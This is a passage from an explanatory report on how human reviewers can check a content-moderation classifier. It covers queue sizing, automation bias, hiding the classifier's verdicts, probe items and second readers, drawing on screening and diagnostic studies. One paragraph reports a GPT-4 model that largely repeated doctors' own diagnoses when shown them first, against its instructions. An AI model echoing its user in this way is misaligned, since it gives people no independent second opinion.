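Appeals, like reviews of flagged items, mainly correct false alarms, because they mostly come from people whose content the operator has removed or labelled. Bluesky has a label for sexual art, such as drawings of fictional characters. Singh and colleagues cite the company's 2024 moderation report, in which Bluesky explains that it mostly applied this label when users appealed against an automated label on their art. Appeals could bring missed content to reviewers only if users can also contest decisions to leave content up.

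#### Replies without their thread

Reported posts are often replies, but Singh and colleagues' annotators saw each labelled post by itself. They agreed with Bluesky's decision on 90.9% of original posts but only 71.5% of replies, and often noted that they needed more context. Bluesky's moderators may have had that context.

The missing conversation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because replies also tend to contain other kinds of harm. The annotators agreed with 90.5% of the "threat" labels on replies but only 50.5% of the "rude" labels. A death threat is usually clear without the post it answers, whereas an insult may be a joke between friends or a quotation. A review tool should therefore show the thread for suspected rudeness, even though reading it takes longer.

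### Fitting the queue to the reviewers' time

In the worked example, the average passed item takes 5.5 seconds to review, so reviewing the entire passed stream would take about 1,500 hours. If the operator had 100 hours and still required a person to approve every item, each item would get about a third of a second, and reviewers would approve items without examining them.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes this argument for patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Proper review is possible only if:

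number of items × time needed per item ≤ reviewers' available time

When demand exceeds this limit for long, reviewers must either skip some items or examine each one less thoroughly, and oversight becomes nominal. As evidence, Naito cites research on patent examiners. After promotions that cut their time per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

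Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem. If the work grows by 30% a year and nothing else changes, doubling the number of reviewers adds 2.6 years before demand exceeds capacity. Naito's argument is theoretical and doesn't cover content moderation, where an operator can choose to review a sample. But large platforms cannot review everything. Lykouris and Weng cite figures from spring 2023 showing that Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

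The operator therefore has to compare the review time per miss in each queue. The table uses the worked example's assumptions and an average of 5.5 seconds for every queue except crowded scenes.

| Queue | Review time per miss in the queue | Misses out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged items | No misses to find | All 100 |
| Random passed items | 15 hours | None, if the sample is large enough |
| Crowded passed items | 3.4 hours | 40 in other scenes |
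| Items near the cut-off | 30 to 65 minutes | 39 to 72 with lower scores |
| User reports | 9 minutes | 80 that nobody reports |

An operator with 100 hours for the passed stream could spend 3 on all the reports, 30 on all the items near the cut-off, 50 on crowded scenes and 17 on a random sample. The reports would contain 20 of the misses, the items near the cut-off 28 to 61, the crowded-scene queue 15 and the random sample 1, though some misses would appear in more than one queue. A random sample that used all 100 hours would contain fewer than seven. The 17-hour sample would find little directly, but it could reveal a new blind spot or a failed update that the other queues would not show.

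Fixed shares may not work for long because the number of posts and the number of reviewers on duty vary. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that sends a post to people only if the expected harm from leaving the decision to the classifier exceeds the harm from delaying other reviews. The rule becomes more selective when many similar posts are already waiting. They also reserve one place in the queue for a post whose label would help the classifier learn, even if the rule would not otherwise send it. In simulations, their method did better than rules that ignored the length of the queue.

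When there isn't time to review every crowded scene fully, the operator can review fewer of them or rush them all. With 15.3 hours, for example, reviewers could spend the full 15 seconds on each of about 3,700 crowded pictures or 5.5 seconds on each of 10,000. If the chance of spotting the harm rises in proportion to the time spent, both plans will find the same number of misses. The smaller sample is still better because reviewers spend less of their time opening pictures. It also leaves the other 6,300 pictures marked as unreviewed, whereas rushed reviewers would mark them as safe after searching only about a third of each scene.

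## Deciding when reviewers see the classifier's verdict

Reviewers who have enough time for each picture may still repeat a classifier's misses if they know its verdicts and rely on them too much. This automation bias can occur even when the reviewers and the classifier have different weaknesses. The operator therefore has to decide whether to show reviewers the verdict before they judge an item, afterwards or not at all.

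### How seeing a verdict creates shared misses

When the classifier doesn't flag an item, reviewers may assume it is harmless and search it less thoroughly. If the classifier marks part of a picture, reviewers may also pay less attention to the rest. For example, a box around a child's beer in a party photograph could lead a reviewer to overlook a nude figure in the background.

The earlier example of plain and crowded pictures, in which the classifier misses 14% of harmful pictures, can show how much damage this might do. Suppose reviewers now see each verdict first and copy it for a random quarter of the pictures.

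| | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pictures that reviewers miss | 12% | 12.5% |
| Classifier's misses that reviewers also miss | 30% | 47.5% |
| Harmful pictures that both miss | 4.2% | 6.7% |

Reviewers' overall miss rate barely changes, because copying also prevents some misses on pictures that the classifier caught. It is a weighted average:

reviewers' miss rate = share copied × classifier's miss rate + share not copied × reviewers' own miss rate

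If the classifier is more accurate than the reviewers, copying its verdicts makes them more accurate too, but it also increases the number of harmful pictures that both miss. People can therefore perform better with AI advice in a study even though they have become a worse check on the AI.

The damage also depends on how the operator uses the two verdicts. If the operator removes a picture whenever either the classifier or the reviewer flags it, only harmful pictures that both miss get through, and copying raises their number by more than half. If the reviewer's decision is final, copying raises the share of harmful pictures that get through only from 12% to 12.5%.

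### Marks on mammograms

Much of the evidence comes from computer-aided detection, software that marks possible cancers in breast screening. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software.

Professionals follow wrong advice too. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

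Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether the timing of the marks matters. People without medical training practised recognising cancers, then searched 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The simulated software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 of the images with cancer and left the other 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the cancer-free images.

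Each experiment compared showing the marks immediately with making them available only after people had answered. In the first experiment's delayed condition, people could ask to see the marks after answering, while in the second's they always saw them. In both, they could then change their answer.

| When the marks appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: at once | 26% | 30% |
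| Experiment 1: on request | 32% | 17% |
| Experiment 2: at once | 29% | No reliable difference from the row below |
| Experiment 2: after the person's own search | 21% | No reliable difference from the row above |

People asked for the marks on only 34% of the images, and they didn't ask reliably more often when there was a cancer. This makes sense, because someone who has overlooked a cancer has no particular reason to feel unsure. False alarms fell because people saw fewer misleading marks. When people did ask and the mark was wrong, they raised more false alarms than those who saw the marks right away.

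Showing people the marks after they had searched on their own reduced misses overall, but the gain came from images with a mark in the wrong place. Kunar suggests that people took such a mark as a sign that they had overlooked something. They only had to say whether a cancer was present, so some may have answered correctly without finding it. A content operator can avoid this uncertainty by asking reviewers to point to the harm.

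People also missed more of the correctly marked cancers when the marks came later (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. An operator therefore gains less from delaying the marks when the software marks the right place more often.

The delay made no reliable difference for unmarked cancers. This result matters most for a safety classifier, because a harmful item the classifier passed is like a cancer the software didn't mark. The experiment had only 20 people and 20 unmarked cancers per condition, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. But it gives no evidence that just delaying the verdict helps reviewers catch more of these misses.

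One possible reason is that people search less carefully when they expect a second check. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people looked at less of each image on their first search if they knew that software marks would appear afterward. Reviewers who know that a classifier has checked an item might also search less carefully, even if they never see its verdict.

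### Written messages and warnings

A bright mark attracts attention even when people try to ignore it, so a written message beside the picture might cause less automation bias. Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested this in *The message matters* with 152 people in four groups. Each person searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer, and the simulated software missed ten of the cancers. Two groups saw a message only on suspect images, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other two groups also saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on all the others.

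Overall, people still missed more of the cancers that the software had failed to report, so attention-grabbing marks can't fully explain automation bias. The difference was larger when every image carried a message. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspect images and nothing on the others missed the fewest cancers. False alarms did not differ reliably between the groups.

People who saw "Cancer Likely" on suspect images only were more likely to miss a cancer when the message appeared, which doesn't fit the pattern, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. They also had no group that worked without messages, so the experiment compares kinds of message but doesn't show whether any was better than none. Still, a content operator has good reason not to put a "safe" label on items that its classifier passed.

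Operators could also warn reviewers that the classifier makes mistakes. In Kunar and Watson's first experiment, a mild warning that computer-aided detection (CAD) marks could cause people to miss a cancer had no detectable effect compared with a message that praised the marks. They then tried a much stronger warning, which ended "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The comparison group read that the marks were accurate and should be used.

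When half the images contained a cancer, the strong warning reduced false alarms and misses on images with a mark in the wrong place, and it did not increase misses of correctly marked cancers. The statistical evidence for these benefits was weak, however, and the warning did not reliably help people find unmarked cancers. When only 10% of the images contained a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. If reviewers should ignore the verdict, hiding it is simpler than telling them to ignore it.

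### Advice from language models

Training may not protect people from wrong advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

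Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment. They also listed the correct diagnosis first less often, by 18.3 percentage points. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three altered ones, the drop on those three would be about twice as large.

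The trial compared flawed advice with correct advice and had no group without advice, so part of the loss could come from doctors lacking correct advice rather than being misled by flawed advice. The result still suggests that telling overseers about automation bias, as expected under the EU's AI Act, may do little to prevent it.

Models can also copy people's answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the model's analysis first, while others gave the model their own answers along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers.

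When the model answered after the doctor, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases, compared with 3% of another 29 when it answered first. Everett and colleagues made this comparison after noticing the pattern in the transcripts. Some of the repeated diagnoses may have been correct, but a model can't offer much of a second opinion if it repeats the doctor's list.

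The same could happen if an operator uses a model to check reviewers' decisions. The operator can easily prevent this by leaving the reviewer's decision out of the model's input, but a reviewer who has seen the classifier's verdict can't forget it as easily.

People may also interpret new evidence to fit an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions, first alone and then after talking to a language model. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time.

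Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were less inclined than the others to adopt the model's preferred answer, and were right more often when that answer was wrong. However, reading the arguments did not reliably improve accuracy overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Asking reviewers to check a verdict they have already seen may therefore strengthen their belief in it.

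### When showing the verdict helps

Several trials found that AI advice improved people's decisions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, after statistical adjustment, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 62% without it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors scored 75% without the model, 82% when they consulted it after making their own assessment and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The difference between 82% and 85% was not reliable, but doctors who saw the analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

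Seeing the model's answer first also cut the average time per case from about 12 minutes to 10.5 among doctors who followed the instructions. These are real benefits, but the model alone scored 87%, so doctors could improve their scores by copying it.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, about an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI model outperformed most of them, but using it did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. Its advice helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the model was confident.

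Rajpurkar proposed showing AI advice only to doctors who are unsure. In content review, this could help a reviewer who is unsure whether a suggestive pose breaks the rules, but it would not help one who confidently passes a crowded picture because they didn't notice the nude figure.

The value of a verdict therefore depends on the information it gives the reviewer. A flag can include the suspected harm and its location, which saves searching. A "passed" verdict can't help reviewers find harm. It can speed up their work and prevent false alarms, but mainly by encouraging them to agree with the classifier. In the worked example from the previous section, only 0.01% of passed items are harmful, so a reviewer who approved all of them would be right 99.99% of the time while missing every harmful item.

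An operator could show reviewers the classifier's verdict on flagged items and hide it on passed ones, but this works only if reviewers can't guess the hidden verdicts. When only flagged items show a verdict, reviewers can infer that an item without one passed. Putting passed items in a separate queue also reveals the verdict. To prevent this, the operator has to mix flagged and passed items in one queue and hide the verdict on both, at least until reviewers have given a first answer.

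In the worked example, mixing flagged and passed pictures in equal numbers would make about 4% of the queue harmful. The two streams should contain similar kinds of pictures, because reviewers will soon notice if the classifier passed all the crowded scenes. Blurring only the flagged pictures or sorting the queue by risk score would also reveal the verdict.

### What each arrangement costs

#### Judging first

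Reviewers can record a decision before they see the verdict, and then reconsider. This preserves their independent judgement for an audit and lets them correct some misses, but it takes longer. In Kunar's second experiment, the second answer added about 0.5 seconds to the 1.3 seconds for the first, and a moderator who looks again properly would need more time.

Seeing the verdict can also lead a reviewer to change a correct decision to a wrong one. When Everett and colleagues' doctors saw the model's answer after giving their own, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. A content operator can reduce this risk by revealing the verdict only when the classifier flagged an item and the reviewer passed it. A reviewer who correctly reported harm would then not see a contrary verdict that might lead them to withdraw the report.

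The number of second looks depends on how accurate the flags are. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of harmful items and wrongly report 1% of harmless ones. If 96% of the flagged items are harmful, roughly the share suggested by the Bluesky labels, reviewers would have to look again at about 14% of them. In the worked example, where most flags are false alarms, the figure would be 92%.

#### Judging in parallel

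Reviewers can also judge without ever seeing the verdict, while a program compares the two decisions. Amoei and colleagues recommend that doctors judge before or in parallel with a model, and that a second, independent doctor settle any disagreement. Without the verdict, reviewers lose the speed and guidance that a correct flag provides, and the extra decisions cost money.

Rechecking the 100 or so reports from a random sample of 10,000 passed items adds only about 1% to the number of decisions. For flagged items in the worked example, second reviews would nearly double the work.

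The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first one decided, since reviewers can copy each other's decisions as well as the classifier's. But a second reviewer who isn't told where to look may overlook the same small figure and wrongly overrule a correct report. The first reviewer could mark the suspected harm, and the tool could show the second reviewer an enlarged view of that area without revealing the decision. Mixing in enlarged views of harmless areas would keep the second reviewer from assuming that every enlarged area is harmful. The second reviewer should also be able to open the full image.

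#### Evidence without a verdict

An enlarged view gives a reviewer evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues tested this approach on the 280 sentences their fact-checking system was least confident about. Depending on their group, people saw either none of the system's output or different parts of it, such as search results, quotations from websites, its reasoning or its verdict.

| What people saw | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
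|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the system | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Reliably worse than people working alone |

Search results and quotations were the only help that reliably improved people's accuracy overall. Showing people the system's arguments for opposite verdicts did not mislead them, but it did not help them either, even when the system was right.

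In a later round, when people from the same pool had become better at checking facts with practice, search results and quotations no longer reliably helped. Adding the system's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than when they worked alone. Experienced moderators may therefore gain little from search results and quotations on familiar items, though these could still help when they lack specific knowledge, such as the meaning of new slang.

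The evidence shown to reviewers can also reveal the classifier's verdict or repeat its blind spot. If a tool enlarges only the figures the classifier flags, it will leave out the nude figure the classifier missed. Enlarging every part of the picture avoids this but gives reviewers more to look at. For text, the tool can show the whole thread, a translation or an explanation of unfamiliar words without singling out the passages the classifier flags as harmful.

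#### Measuring the effect of the verdict

An operator can run the paired-error audit on the same items with two groups of reviewers, one that sees the classifier's verdicts and one that doesn't. In the copying example, the group that sees the verdicts would miss 47.5% of the classifier's misses, compared with 30% for the other group. About 200 known misses per group would very probably be enough to detect that difference.

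The group that sees the classifier's verdicts should first use them on ordinary items for a while. If the test consists mostly of the classifier's mistakes, reviewers will soon stop trusting it, and the operator will underestimate how often they copy its verdicts in their normal work.

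## Keeping reviewers able to find rare and unfamiliar cases

Hiding the classifier's verdict keeps a reviewer's judgement independent, but it doesn't make rare harm easier to find. The low-prevalence effect still applies, and some of the harm a classifier misses may be a kind that reviewers rarely see. Airport baggage screeners have the same problem, because they may never see a real bomb, so many airports show them fictitious ones.

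### Fictitious threats in real baggage

Threat image projection is software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was fictitious. The software also records what share of these threats each screener finds. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

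Scores on fictitious threats probably make screeners look better than they are. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the fictitious threats. But when 51 professional screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects or float at odd angles. Others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Such threats should be easier to spot than real ones, and screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. The scores still help compare screeners, since those who find more fictitious threats also do better in a certification test.

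The system may also improve detection directly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that didn't. But the performance data are classified, so public evidence on how such probes work comes mainly from laboratory studies.

### Probes help people find what the probes resemble

In the same paper, Mark Becker and three colleagues describe four experiments. In the first, 102 students searched for a T among similar-looking Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Each student searched two sets of 250 such displays, one of which had 50 extra displays added. For about half the students, the extra displays were probes, which all contained a T and appeared at random among the rest. The other students got the extra displays in a single block, and half of those displays contained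 a T. After each extra display, the screen showed whether it had contained a T and, if so, where.

The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when they also had the extra ones. Both arrangements worked about equally well, and false alarms stayed near 2% or lower. Spreading the probes out has the advantage of letting an employer track a reviewer's performance throughout a shift.

The second experiment tested whether probes for one target help people find another. This time 160 people looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. Without probes, each letter appeared in 10% of the displays.

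| Share of probes with this letter | Share of all displays with this letter | Effect on finding it in ordinary displays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | No gain |
| 20% | 12.5% | Small gain |
| 50% | 20% | Clear gain |
| 80% | 27.5% | Clear gain |
| 100% | 32.5% | Largest gain |

Probes for one letter did not help people find the other. The unprobed letter became a slightly smaller share of everything they saw, but they did not become reliably worse at finding it.

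The third experiment used eye tracking to find out why. The researchers gave 32 people larger displays, with four-fifths of the probes containing one letter and a fifth the other. Probes raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, mostly because the share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. Probes did not reliably reduce the share that people looked at but failed to report, which was roughly 14% without probes and 12% with them. With probes, people looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in probes. They did not search more thoroughly, and looked at between 16 and 17 of the 24 items before correctly answering "absent", with or without probes.

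In the other three experiments, people took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds longer to answer "absent" when they had probes, so more patient searching may explain part of the benefit. It can't explain all of it, because more patient searching should also have helped people find the unprobed letter.

The last experiment tested whether probes work without feedback. About half of the 81 participants got no feedback, so their probes looked like any other display. Across both groups, detection of the frequently probed letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not reliable. The benefit of probes did not differ reliably between the groups, so the researchers concluded that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common.

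The group with feedback found more targets (75% against 68%), but these averages include the displays people searched without probes, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers still recommend feedback, especially after a missed probe. People without feedback missed about 30% of the probes, and those missed probes couldn't make the target seem more common. Feedback on every ordinary item tends to make people stricter, but Caruso and colleagues explain that giving feedback only during periods with many targets leads people to expect more of them afterwards.

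Probes can help even if they aren't exact copies of the target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes earlier experiments in which people found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. How similar a probe has to be is still unknown. Using varied weapons as probes might make people more alert to weapons in general, but the letters in Becker's experiments were too simple to show this.

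### Building probes from known misses

These experiments suggest that it would be a mistake for a content operator to take its probes from the flagged stream, although none of them involved a classifier. The flagged stream is the easiest source because it contains plenty of confirmed harm. But probes that the classifier already catches would draw reviewers' attention to the same kinds of harm and would not help them find the kinds it misses.

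Probes drawn from pictures the classifier catches would also give misleading scores. In the earlier example of plain and crowded pictures, the classifier catches 860 of 1,000 harmful pictures, and 88% of those are plain. Reviewers would miss only 9% of probes drawn from those 860, but they miss 30% of the pictures the classifier misses. An operator that relied on the probe scores would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch the classifier's misses.

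The operator does better to start with confirmed misses that it has traced to a context shift. It can make several variants of each by placing the same harmful element in different harmless scenes, such as a nude figure in a concert audience, on a busy beach and in a photograph of adults at a school reunion. It then runs the variants through the classifier and keeps the ones that pass, except any that passed only because the editing covered or shrank the figure.

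The airport study suggests further precautions. The operator should edit some harmless pictures in the same way, for example by inserting a clothed figure, so that traces of editing don't give the probes away. Airports can prepare complete images of bags with threats in advance and remove the unrealistic ones, but only where screeners can't see the actual bag. Content operators don't face this restriction, because their reviewers have no physical bag to compare with the picture. Riz à Porta and colleagues also found that threats looked more realistic in full, cluttered bags than among loose items in a tray, but they advise putting some threats in trays because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to trays. For the same reason, an operator should put some probes in plain pictures.

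Operators can tell reviewers that their queue contains probes. Chen and Howe told participants about the extra targets and why they were there, and detection still seems to have improved. Operators have to keep adding probes, because the effect of a block with many targets wears off within a few dozen displays. They should also reserve some probes for measuring performance, since reviewers may remember a picture they have already received feedback on.

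We don't know how many probes a queue needs. Becker's experiments started with targets in 10% or 20% of displays and added one probe for every three to five ordinary displays. In the worked example of the passed stream, only 0.01% of items are harmful. Raising that to 10% would take about one probe for every nine real items, and raising it to 1% would take one for every 99. The lower rate would require far fewer probes and expose reviewers to less harmful material, but these experiments don't show whether it would be enough.

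The more blind spots an operator knows of, the less often it can test reviewers on each one. An operator that knows of 20 and shows each reviewer 50 probes a day can test each blind spot only two or three times a day. It could use more probes for the kinds of cases that do the most harm or that reviewers miss most often. Fifty probes are also too few to judge an individual reviewer after one day. If a reviewer misses 30% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

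Operators can't build probes for blind spots they haven't discovered. Probes for known kinds of miss might even make unknown kinds harder to find when time is short, because reviewers will look first at whatever resembles the probes. In the second experiment, detection of the unprobed letter did not reliably get worse, but people could search for as long as they liked. Operators therefore still need to check random samples of passed items, and they can turn each new kind of miss they find into a probe.

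### Probes or a second reader

Probes take up time that a second reader could use to check the same items. Chen and Howe compared these two uses of reviewers' time in a simulation of breast screening. In one arrangement, two people searched each image independently and a third settled disagreements, as in the Australian state of Victoria. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to catch trials, extra images that always contained a target. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

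Chen and Howe compared catch trials with double screening in two experiments, each with 34 participants. In the first, participants looked for a faint letter T. Catch trials probably led to more hits than double screening, but the evidence for better sensitivity was weak. In the second, participants looked for a fuzzy disc that was easy to confuse with the background. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

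This is compatible with Becker's results, because Becker and his colleagues compared catch trials with no help, whereas Chen and Howe compared them with a second reader. The way Chen and Howe counted false alarms also put catch trials at a disadvantage. Anything the searcher reported went to a reviewer, and if that reviewer rejected it, a second one could still accept it.

The kind of target probably also matters. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, people could usually tell the T from the background, so expecting more targets raised hits more than false alarms. The fuzzy disc was harder to distinguish, and people accepted more doubtful cases. Probes should therefore help more with a small nude figure in a crowd than with a suggestive pose, where they might mainly produce false alarms. An operator that introduces probes should check whether false alarms rise.

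#### How much a second reader adds

Evidence on whether a second reader helps is mixed. Wolfe and his colleagues found in 2007 that pairs of people missed only slightly fewer rare weapons in baggage images than single searchers did. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, found that a second reader substantially reduced misses when people without medical training searched mammograms. They let participants correct accidental responses, since such errors may have inflated the misses in the earlier experiment.

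Pairs in the same room improved because they became more sensitive, while pairs in separate rooms improved because they became more willing to report a cancer, as one would expect if a report from either person counts. Whether the two searched the images in the same order made no difference, so reversing the order for one reader is unlikely to make up for tiredness at the end of a shift.

Kunar and colleagues also review studies from clinics. One meta-analysis found that double reading detected more cancers and led to fewer recalls of healthy women, but several later studies found little or no benefit. Clinics struggle to measure the benefit because they learn of a cancer that both readers missed only if it turns up later.

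A second reader helps most if misses are random rather than determined by the image. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by showing people each display twice. If misses were purely random, missing a target once would not make missing it again more likely, whereas if the display determined them, people would miss the same targets both times. The results were closer to random, at about 20% of the way from purely random to fully determined for isolated targets and 30% for targets in crowded clusters.

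People missed 31% of the crowded targets and 22% of the isolated ones. Based on these averages, a second look would leave roughly 16% of the crowded targets and 8% of the isolated ones unfound. That is a large improvement, but the same person took both looks, and targets were common, appearing in half the displays. Two reviewers might share more or fewer misses than one person's two looks do.

A second look helps less when the target is hard to see. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which 22 people searched each display twice. They missed a target both times in 4.8% of displays with two clearly visible targets, and in 17.8% of displays where one of the two was faint. An operator can't expect a second reviewer to make up for a dark or blurred picture.

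#### A second look or a new item

Hospitals and airports have to decide every case, but a content operator usually reviews only a sample of what its classifier passed, so it can spend extra review time on new items instead of second looks. Suppose a batch of crowded pictures contains 12 harmful ones and reviewers catch 70% of them, or 8.4 on average. In a second review of the same batch, they would catch about 2.5 more if their misses are independent, and fewer if they tend to miss the same pictures. In a first review of a similar new batch, they would catch another 8.4.

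Second readers therefore make more sense for short queues that reviewers can finish, such as user reports, and for audits that need reliable labels. The two reviewers could also divide the work, with one checking for nudity and the other for weapons and signs of self-harm. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an earlier study in which people missed fewer rare targets when different observers looked for different types than when each looked for all of them.

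### Learning what harmless items look like

Another approach is to train people on harmless items so that anything unfamiliar stands out. This may work well for kinds of harm that nobody can describe in advance. Homemade bombs, for example, can look like almost anything, whereas phones and shoes vary much less.

In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) divided 60 novices into three groups, each of which practised sorting 196 X-ray images of single objects into categories. One group saw only threats, one saw only harmless objects and one saw half of each. The researchers told the harmless-only group to treat anything they didn't recognise as dangerous. Everyone then judged 168 bags, half of which contained a threat that nobody had seen in training.

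| Training | Threats found | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 |
| Harmless objects only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 |
| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 |

Training on harmless objects alone made people better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, but it also made them less willing to call a bag dangerous, so they missed more threats. Training on both threats and harmless objects kept almost all of the improvement in telling bags apart and avoided most of the extra misses. Compared with training on threats alone, it halved false alarms and lowered the detection rate by only four percentage points. Half the test bags contained a threat. Threats are much rarer in real screening, so the group least willing to call a bag dangerous might miss even more of them there.

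A content operator could adapt mixed training by showing new reviewers many ordinary pictures from beaches, parties, hospitals and sports events along with known harmful ones. It could also tell them to send anything they can't classify to a specialist. This wouldn't help with a harmful detail that looks ordinary, such as a coded phrase on a poster.

Training helped much less with cluttered images. In a later experiment with 32 people, the researchers added more sessions, objects in groups of three and practice bags with feedback. People with this training found 81% of threats in ordinary bags, compared with 74% for people who spent the same time on practice bags alone. When the objects overlapped heavily, the first group found 44% and the second 41%. Reviewers who know what ordinary scenes look like may still miss a person partly hidden behind others.

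### Remedies that failed

Several simpler ideas have not reduced the low-prevalence effect. Forcing people to wait before they answer doesn't work (see the section on rarity). Two research teams used eye tracking to show people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at, but people neither searched more thoroughly nor missed fewer rare targets. Showing half of the items first and the rest a moment later didn't help either. Filming people while they searched improved their detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Adding a countdown or a map of unsearched areas to a review tool may therefore make the review seem more careful without helping reviewers catch more harm.

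The effect did disappear when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. People often picked the real target when there was one, but they also had to pick something when there wasn't. The effect returned when researchers in a later study also asked people whether the chosen item really was a target.

Muhl-Richardson and colleagues also tried two additions to their training on harmless objects. Sorting the objects into broad groups such as "wearables" worked no better than sorting them alphabetically, and paying people according to their results made no reliable difference. The experiments were too small to rule out modest benefits.

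An operator could choose people who already search well, because it is so hard to change how people search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* tested 141 students on a search in which 10% of displays contained a target. Five measures together explained more than half of the variation in their results: visual memory, sustained attention, control of attention, introversion and performance on a similar search with frequent targets. The last was by far the best predictor (r = 0.67) and alone would explain about 45% of the variation. That search took only 54 displays after practice, so an operator could easily give applicants a similar test with crowded pictures instead of letters.

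The students who did best also took longer before answering that a target was absent (r = 0.79). Forced waiting may fail because people don't have to spend the added time searching. The results come from students searching for letters. The researchers also fitted their model to the same people whose results it explained, so its predictions would probably be less accurate for new applicants. A test with frequent targets also can't show how someone will respond to a kind of harm they have never seen.
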